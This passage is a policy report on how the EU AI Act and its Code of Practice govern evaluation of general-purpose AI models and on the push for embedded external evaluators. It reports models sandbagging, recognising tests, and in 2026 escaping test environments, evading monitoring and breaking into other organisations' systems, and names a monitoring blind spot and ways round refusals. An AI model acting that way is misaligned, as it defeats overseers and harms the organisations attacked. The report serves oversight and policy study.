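# Independent evaluation of AI models under the EU AI Act: what evaluators need and what their results can show

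## What the Act requires of AI models and who may test them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It mainly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, which must meet detailed requirements; uses such as chatbots, which carry a duty to inform people; and the many remaining uses, which the law leaves alone. Separate rules cover the large models that many AI products now run on, and require the companies behind the most capable ones to test them for serious risks. The Act only partly settles who else may test these models and on what terms.

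### Models, systems and providers

Recital 97 of the Act describes AI models as "essential components of AI systems", a phrase the European Commission quotes in its answers to frequently asked questions. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a user interface, standing instructions and filters. An AI agent, meaning software that acts on its surroundings rather than only answering questions, will usually be a system with a general-purpose model inside it, and the Commission applies the rules for both models and systems to it.

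Someone who types questions into a public chatbot is testing the whole system, not the model alone. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter the company put in front of the model. Another company could build a product on the same model without the filter.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the working threshold as 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

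The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A provider can be based outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is offered as a download, through a cloud service, as a built-in feature of an app, or through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). It also counts some internal use, where a company needs the model to supply a product or service to others or where the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission does not treat every modification of an existing model as a new model, so a firm that modifies someone else's model does not automatically take on the full set of duties.

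### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act sets its heaviest duties only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact, so the category is meant to change as the most advanced models improve.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, lists two conditions, either of which puts a model in the category. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which must be established with technical tools such as benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The second is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act sets up.

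The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the working threshold for general-purpose models. In July 2025 CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the 10²⁵ threshold, though all four have long since been superseded. In practice, most classifications rest on this presumption. Training compute is at best a rough guide to ability, but a company can calculate it from its own records before anyone tests the model. Under recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the provider should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will.

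The provider can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to Commission guidelines summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Test results can therefore decide whether the heavier duties apply.

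The threshold may not pick out the right models for long. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. On the day its safety chapter came out, the independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had designed it for only about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement, at the top of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability criteria, or give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

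As for the risks themselves, the Code names four that its signatories must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

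### Two legal tracks

The Act sets different rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and much of the confusion about "AI audits" in Europe comes from mixing up the two.

A high-risk system is one whose use could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, it needs a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, this assessment involves an outside organisation called a notified body.

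The Act does not require anyone to certify a general-purpose model before its release, however capable the model is. The provider must meet a set of duties and be able to show the Commission that it has done so, either by following the Code of Practice or by other means.

One product can involve both tracks. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, the firm needs a conformity assessment for the tool. The model's provider doesn't need one, but it must give the firm enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, extended this to companies in the same group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products under sectoral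 safety law.

"Audit" is not the Act's term for testing a model. The provisions on models speak of "evaluation". When the European Parliament and Council refer to "audit obligations" in the Omnibus, they mean a duty under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which applies to very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers and journalists use the word much more loosely, so it helps to fix the terms:

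| Term | What it examines | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model's behaviour under test | The model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks |
| Audit | The provider's claims and practices, against stated criteria | The company ran the tests its policy promised, but kept no records of four of them |
| Conformity assessment | A high-risk system, against the Act's requirements | The system may go on the market |

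The findings are invented, but they show why an audit and a model evaluation cannot replace each other. An auditor can do a thorough job without running the model, and an evaluator can measure the model very precisely without learning anything about how its developer makes decisions.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write and keep up to date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluation found, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a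 free and open-source licence, with its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and other key information public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

The public can see the training summary, but the evaluation results go only to the authorities, on request and under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets. Article 53 does not give outside researchers a way to check a company's test results.

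For models with systemic risk, *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and this includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise while it is still developing the model.
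- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyber-attack.

Article 55 specifies no test protocol, pass mark or number of tests, nor does it specify who should run them. The duty rests on the provider, and using only its own staff would not in itself breach the wording of the article. The Commission may evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But neither Article 53 nor Article 55 gives a university laboratory or a non-profit testing group any right to examine a model. Such a group has to work with whatever the public can use, unless the provider gives it access or the Commission appoints it.

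### The legal status of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice exists because these articles are so brief. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all model providers. The third, on safety and security, spells out Article 55. A company that signs commits to a written framework for managing systemic risk and to giving the AI Office a Model Report, before it places a model on the market, on how it assessed and reduced the model's risks. It also commits, with exceptions, to bringing in external evaluators.

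Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support by late July 2025, according to CSET, while Meta had said it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Signing the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the Act. Both articles reserve the presumption for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, and they allow providers to rely on a code only until such a standard is published. CSET wrote in 2025 that following the Code brings the presumption, but the Act does not support this. The European Parliament and Council confirmed the point in 2026 in recital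 41 of the Omnibus, which states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find the demonstration inadequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that applies an EU law. The Commission must now assess whether the codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its conclusions.

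### What a model evaluation is

The simplest evaluation consists of giving a model tasks, recording what it does and scoring the result by a rule. The Code's safety chapter lists many forms of evaluation, including question sets, longer practical tasks, red-teaming (testers act as attackers) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do something with and without the model's help. The chapter also calls for open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks covers only what its writers thought of.

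Most of the relevant tests measure either a capability or a safeguard. To test a model's capability for cyber-attacks, for example, testers build an isolated copy of a company network with a known security flaw, give the model a command line and count how many of its fifty attempts to break in succeed. To test the safeguards, they ask the version of the model that customers use for help with a break-in, which it should refuse. They then try to get round the refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or posing as a security firm, and count how often they succeed.

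Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. If the model refuses a task during a capability test, testers can't tell whether it could have done it, so they need a version with as few safeguards as possible, which developers often call "helpful-only". A safeguard test needs a version that has the safeguards being tested.

This raises the question of what "the model" refers to. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. A company may test one checkpoint, train for another month and release a later one. It may also sell several variants of a model with different tools or safeguards. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, and "model" covers whichever versions are relevant in the context. This is sensible drafting, but the tester still has to find out which version is being tested.

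Results depend just as heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A model that fails a task on one try with a plain question may succeed when it has a debugger, more computing time for each answer and a hundred tries. Testers can also write better prompts, add software that lets the model plan and use tools, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on the kind of task being tested). Signatories of the Code must use elicitation at least as strong as a realistic wrongdoer could manage. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by "sandbagging", or performing below its real ability. A single success shows that the model can do a task, but repeated failures may only mean that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to do so.

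How much testers can do depends on their access. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or settings, and white-box access adds the weights and full internal workings. Whatever the access, the Code requires evaluations to meet a scientific standard with three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

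### When the rules apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55, for models placed on the market from this day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment |
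| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For the first year, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from companies and holding what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". It still prefers to start with such talks, but since 2 August 2026 it can also demand documents and access to models. Providers that break the rules now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose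 firm represents model providers in the EU.

The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Guides from before that summer, including the European Commission's FAQ, may still show the old dates. The postponement did not affect the rules for AI models, which are already in force. Unlike the high-risk rules, they have no established system for outside assessment, so it still has to be worked out who should test models and how.

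There are four main views on who should test AI models. Some would leave testing mainly to the provider, while others want external evaluators to work inside the company for long periods with access like an employee's. A third group favors accredited auditors who follow published standards, and a fourth wants the public authority itself to do the testing. They disagree about how much access an evaluator needs, whether a second evaluator can get the same result, whether the tested model is the one on the market, who counts as independent and qualified, and what a test result proves about compliance.

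## The case for testing by the provider

Supporters of testing by the provider argue that the company that built a model should run the tests and bring in external evaluators only where they add something its own staff cannot. In Europe, these supporters have mostly been the companies themselves and their trade associations. They made their case between November 2024 and July 2025, while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice.

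Supporters of provider testing start from the wording of the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models in first draft of AI code of conduct* compared the code's first draft with Recital 114, which refers to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". CCIA Europe (2024), a lobby group for technology companies, added that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment when they negotiated the Act. In its view, a code that brought the idea back would overturn the legislative process. The legal point is sound as far as it goes, since Article 55 does not specify who runs the tests, but it is weaker against a voluntary code.

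### Why companies want to test in-house

Microsoft and Google set out their reasons in papers to German ministries in early 2025. Their 2025 entries in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbying, include Microsoft's papers on the second and third drafts of the Code and Google's paper on the second draft.

The people who trained a model know what went into it and where earlier versions failed, while an outsider has to learn this from them. The final Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly reflects this by treating a provider as having enough insight into any model it developed itself. Signatories must also run lighter tests at set points during development, which probably only their own staff could do routinely.

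Outside testing also takes time. Google warned in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) that mandatory third-party assessment would create "bottlenecks". The final Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of a proper search for evaluators. The search and the evaluation would take eight weeks if done one after the other, but a company can search while it is still training the model, so the delay should be shorter.

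Testing by the provider also helps protect the company's secrets. Google feared for its intellectual property, and the weights need even more protection, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Under the Code, signatories must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Each outside organisation with deep access is another target for such a group. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, when the usual practice was to admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. The need for secrecy is a weak argument against black-box testing.

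Some test material is dangerous. A good set of questions about making a pathogen shows a reader which steps are difficult, and a helpful-only model may supply the answers. The first draft of the Code let signatories hold back evaluation tools for such reasons. But the danger justifies careful handling more than in-house testing. Governments have much of the expertise on nuclear and biological weapons, so a company may need outsiders to write the questions.

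Microsoft made its best argument against mandatory external testing in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), where it wrote that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few" and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. A mandate would therefore use up scarce safety staff and money on tests of uncertain worth.

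Microsoft suggested that the Code encourage external assessment before release when three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified assessors. It also wanted credit for looser arrangements, such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and outside contributions to tests that the company runs. The condition about expertise matters most, because a company with a large safety team could nearly always say that it had enough. The proposal would therefore have steered small providers towards outside evaluation and left the largest ones to test their own models.

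### How the duty changed between drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The drafters asked readers when outside testing would be unnecessary and who would count as a suitable evaluator, but defined no exemptions. The Decoder asked whether the AI Office itself had the expertise to test the most complex models.

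The second draft followed in December and included the language on "non-restrictive" access that Microsoft opposed. Several large providers said they would not sign that version, according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), who chaired the drafting, published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. Signatories would now obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release, unless they could deem the model "sufficiently safe". After release, they would help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, described this as a narrowing of third-party evaluation, with a grace period until November 2025. DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, still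 objected, telling Euronews (2025) that mandatory third-party assessment "unfortunately remains in the new draft".

The final text of 10 July 2025 kept the duty but moved it to an appendix and narrowed it. The third draft called for outside *risk assessments*, which would include how the company chose the risks to examine and why it found them acceptable. Appendix 3.5 calls only for outside *model evaluations*, so an external evaluator can now meet its requirements by testing the model well, without looking at the company's reasoning.

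Reactions to the final Code as a whole were mixed. CCIA Europe still called it "a disproportionate burden". The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed the Code's protection of trade secrets, as Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Several members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed the provisions on risk assessment to be weakened at the last minute, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

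### When Appendix 3.5 requires an external evaluator

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must carry out a full risk assessment. For each systemic risk the signatory has identified, both its own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators must test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model may need outside testing for cyber-attacks but not for manipulation.

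One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025, or a later one that has been through the full process and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then compares the two models, and the new one qualifies if:

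- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on short benchmarks, both for general ability and for abilities specific to the risk (the company may disregard a negligible margin, or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk);
- the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

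The company must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

These conditions don't require that an outsider ever tested the reference model. A model from before July 2025 can be the reference without having gone through the Code's process, and a model that used the exemption can be the reference for the next one. A company could in principle use the exemption for a long series of models. This is difficult with flagship models, because a new one normally beats its predecessor on general benchmarks, and unless the gain is minor, it rules out the exemption for every risk. The exemption is better suited to cheaper variants and modest updates.

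The other exemption applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The company must promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. If it still appoints nobody, it may release the model without outside tests, but it must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the exemption depends on failing to appoint evaluators rather than failing to find them, a company that found a good team but couldn't agree terms might also try to use it.

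The company can apply either exemption without asking the AI Office for permission, but it must justify doing so in the Model Report, which is normally due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, and the interim version need not contain the justification. The AI Office could therefore learn why a model had no external testing as late as three weeks after its release.

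### One release worked through the rule

Suppose a company plans to release a coding model in 2027. As its reference it chooses a larger model from 2026, whose Model Report the AI Office already has. It runs short benchmarks on both models for general ability and for the four risks that the Code names. The scores here are invented:

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model | External evaluator needed? |
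|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 71 | 70 | Not a risk in itself |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 40 | 39 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 45 | No |
| Cyber-attacks | 52 | 63 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 30 | 30 | Yes |

The general score has not risen, so the exemption remains possible. The cyber score has risen by far more than a minor amount, which rules out the exemption for that risk. The loss-of-control scores are equal, but the new model can work unattended for days and the old one could not. The company knows of this difference and can foresee that it might raise the risk, so the exemption is unavailable for loss of control too, despite the equal scores.

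The company opens a public call for 20 business days. Two security teams apply and the company appoints one, but no qualified evaluator applies to test for loss of control. The company can still release the model with outside tests on only one of the four risks. In the Model Report it must explain its choice of security team, describe the failed search, and justify the comparison with the reference model for the two remaining risks. It must also treat its own findings on loss of control as less certain.

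If the new model had scored 78 on general ability, the company would probably have needed external evaluators for all four risks, except any for which it had looked for evaluators and failed to find them.

### Whether companies can judge their own work

The main objection to testing by the provider is that the company has a financial interest in the result. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement from the think tank Interface, compares internal testing to "model providers writing their own tests and subsequently grading themselves". It argues that the problem is worse for AI models than for many products because testers have so much freedom in choosing the method. A company can get a reassuring answer without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts or weaker tools.

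Soder and Oueslati pointed out that EU law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms, although the platform assessors were also new to the work. They thought the cost of outside assessment was trivial compared with the millions or billions that large developers spend on training. Small firms that build on a model would gain most, since they cannot make a large supplier prove that its product is safe.

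They also cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence of what conflicts of interest can do. Enron and Wirecard are good evidence against trusting a company's own word. But outside auditors had approved both companies' accounts for years, so the two cases also show that an outsider whom the company pays may not catch the problem.

Microsoft gave the providers' answer in its submissions, arguing that an outside test is not better merely because an outsider ran it. Without agreed ways to judge evaluators, a mandate might produce poor tests labelled independent. This is a fair point about competence, but it does not address the conflict of interest. The shortage of evaluators also justifies a temporary exemption better than a permanent one, since few organisations will train specialists for work that nobody has to buy. Soder and Oueslati proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption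 only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final Code comes close to this, and its example of a public call, at 20 working days, is the same length. But the Code also has a "similarly safe" exemption, which depends on the company's own benchmark results and its own view of what counts as a material difference.

Some of the companies have since changed their position. Google had told the German finance ministry in February 2025 that mandatory third-party assessment contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. By the end of July it had agreed to sign a Code that contained such a duty, though it still feared that the rules would slow AI development in Europe, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*. OpenAI called the Code a practical way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI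 Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, so Appendix 3.5 does not bind it. In 2026 some developers went beyond the Code by pledging to host embedded evaluators.

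## The case for evaluators working inside the company

An external evaluator can meet the requirements of the Code of Practice by testing only the model. Supporters of embedded evaluation think this leaves out most of what matters, because a few weeks of testing a finished model through an API, shortly before release, cannot show how the company uses the model on its own computers or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved. They want outsiders to work inside the company for months or longer, with access like an employee's. The idea gained support in autumn 2026, after several incidents in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

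### Why a test before release may come too late

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behavior, makes this case briefly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, a post of 29 September 2026. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is preparing to do this work itself. The post gives three reasons.

Some of the worst risks may arise while only the company is using the model. Developers let their newest models write code, run experiments and help train other models, often long before release. A model with unintended goals might start running on the company's computers outside anyone's control, or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release comes after this internal use, and a model that the company never releases may get no outside test.

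The danger a model poses also depends on the company's procedures. The same model is a bigger risk in a company whose monitoring misses half of its AI agents than in one where staff follow up every alert. An evaluator who only sends questions through an API can't see the monitoring or the alerts.

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that has this ability and can deceive may look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards (Apollo Research, 2026). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's head, reported signs of awareness in 1 to 2 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, though these models are now old. A more telling result is that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased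 when they added it, so the awareness was changing the test results.

Embedding evaluators in the company addresses the first two problems better than the third. An evaluator in the company's office still has to run tests that the model may recognise. But she can read records of the model's ordinary work and test earlier checkpoints. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, cites evidence that scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then no longer be visible in the released version.

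### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's internal models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, evaded its monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed three cases of its own. During cybersecurity tests, its models had reached the internet through badly configured test environments and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. In August the press reported a similar case at Meta.

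Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but that doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the break-in. Most of the evidence on that question comes from two short visits described by Charnock and colleagues.

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. Because of how Anthropic's software labelled its agents' activity, changing a single setting could remove an agent's traffic from monitoring. METR called this weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug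 within a day of hearing about it. The visit is good evidence that working inside a company reveals faults that an API test cannot. But it covered only some of the monitoring, whereas the three incidents that Anthropic later disclosed began in its test environments.

The other visit followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They could not query the model involved or look at the infrastructure data directly, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, METR's report told readers things they could not learn from OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two companies' reports in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) and found that OpenAI's, unlike METR's, contained essentially none of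 the models' reasoning word for word.

### How embedded evaluation would work

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They ask for at least five things:

- The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and does not make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
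- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
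- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or through their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The signatories want embedding to complement public transparency and wider access for other researchers, and they warn against treating it as a replacement.

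These conditions leave open what evaluators should do once they are inside. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the answer is to take the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to models that covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. A developer should be able to make four claims:

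1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

A single attempt in the company's logs would refute the third claim. Clean logs are much weaker evidence for it, because the monitoring may have missed an attempt. The evaluator therefore has to test the fourth claim before relying heavily on the third. Testing the finished model mainly provides evidence about the second claim, so Apollo also wants access to training records, internal logs and monitoring.

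Apollo Research also concedes that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider could. But it argues that spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building a product, and that a specialist organisation can develop those skills and use them at several companies. This works only if outside review of training becomes normal.

Charnock and colleagues describe the practical arrangements in the most detail. They recommend that evaluators start by examining how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on those agents, and whether models remain aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use. Evaluators would draw on the company's systems, documents and staff, and check each source against the others. They would work inside the company continuously, because its internal systems change quickly, and would publish a detailed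 report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

The paper compares evaluators working inside AI companies to inspectors in older industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the federal bank supervisor keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The comparison supports a permanent presence, but it makes the present arrangements for AI evaluators look better than they are, because those inspectors work for the state and have legal powers.

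The GovAI paper argues that security is a reason to have evaluators work on site, although Google and Microsoft had opposed broad outside access partly to protect their secrets. An evaluator who works remotely needs login details that attackers can steal, while one who works on site can use a company laptop in a supervised room and take nothing away. This protects well against theft of the weights but less well against leaks of know-how, because a person in the office overhears conversations and may later take a job with a competitor. The paper suggests a waiting period to reduce that risk, like the year that certain senior US bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised.

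### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made later that month, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

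The arrangements so far differ a good deal in length and in what the company can keep out of print:

| Arrangement | Team and length | Subject | Company's say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | METR left out some supporting context without marking each gap |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
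| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Models, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redactions in set categories only |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers | Redaction of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavorable |

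The ongoing arrangement with METR is the closest to what the open letter asks for. Anthropic announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of the publication terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a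 redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with three AI evaluators, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine training, testing and internal use under "scoped rules of access". Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the other agreements. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.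 Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

### What redaction did to METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from a report without blocking it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that, from 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

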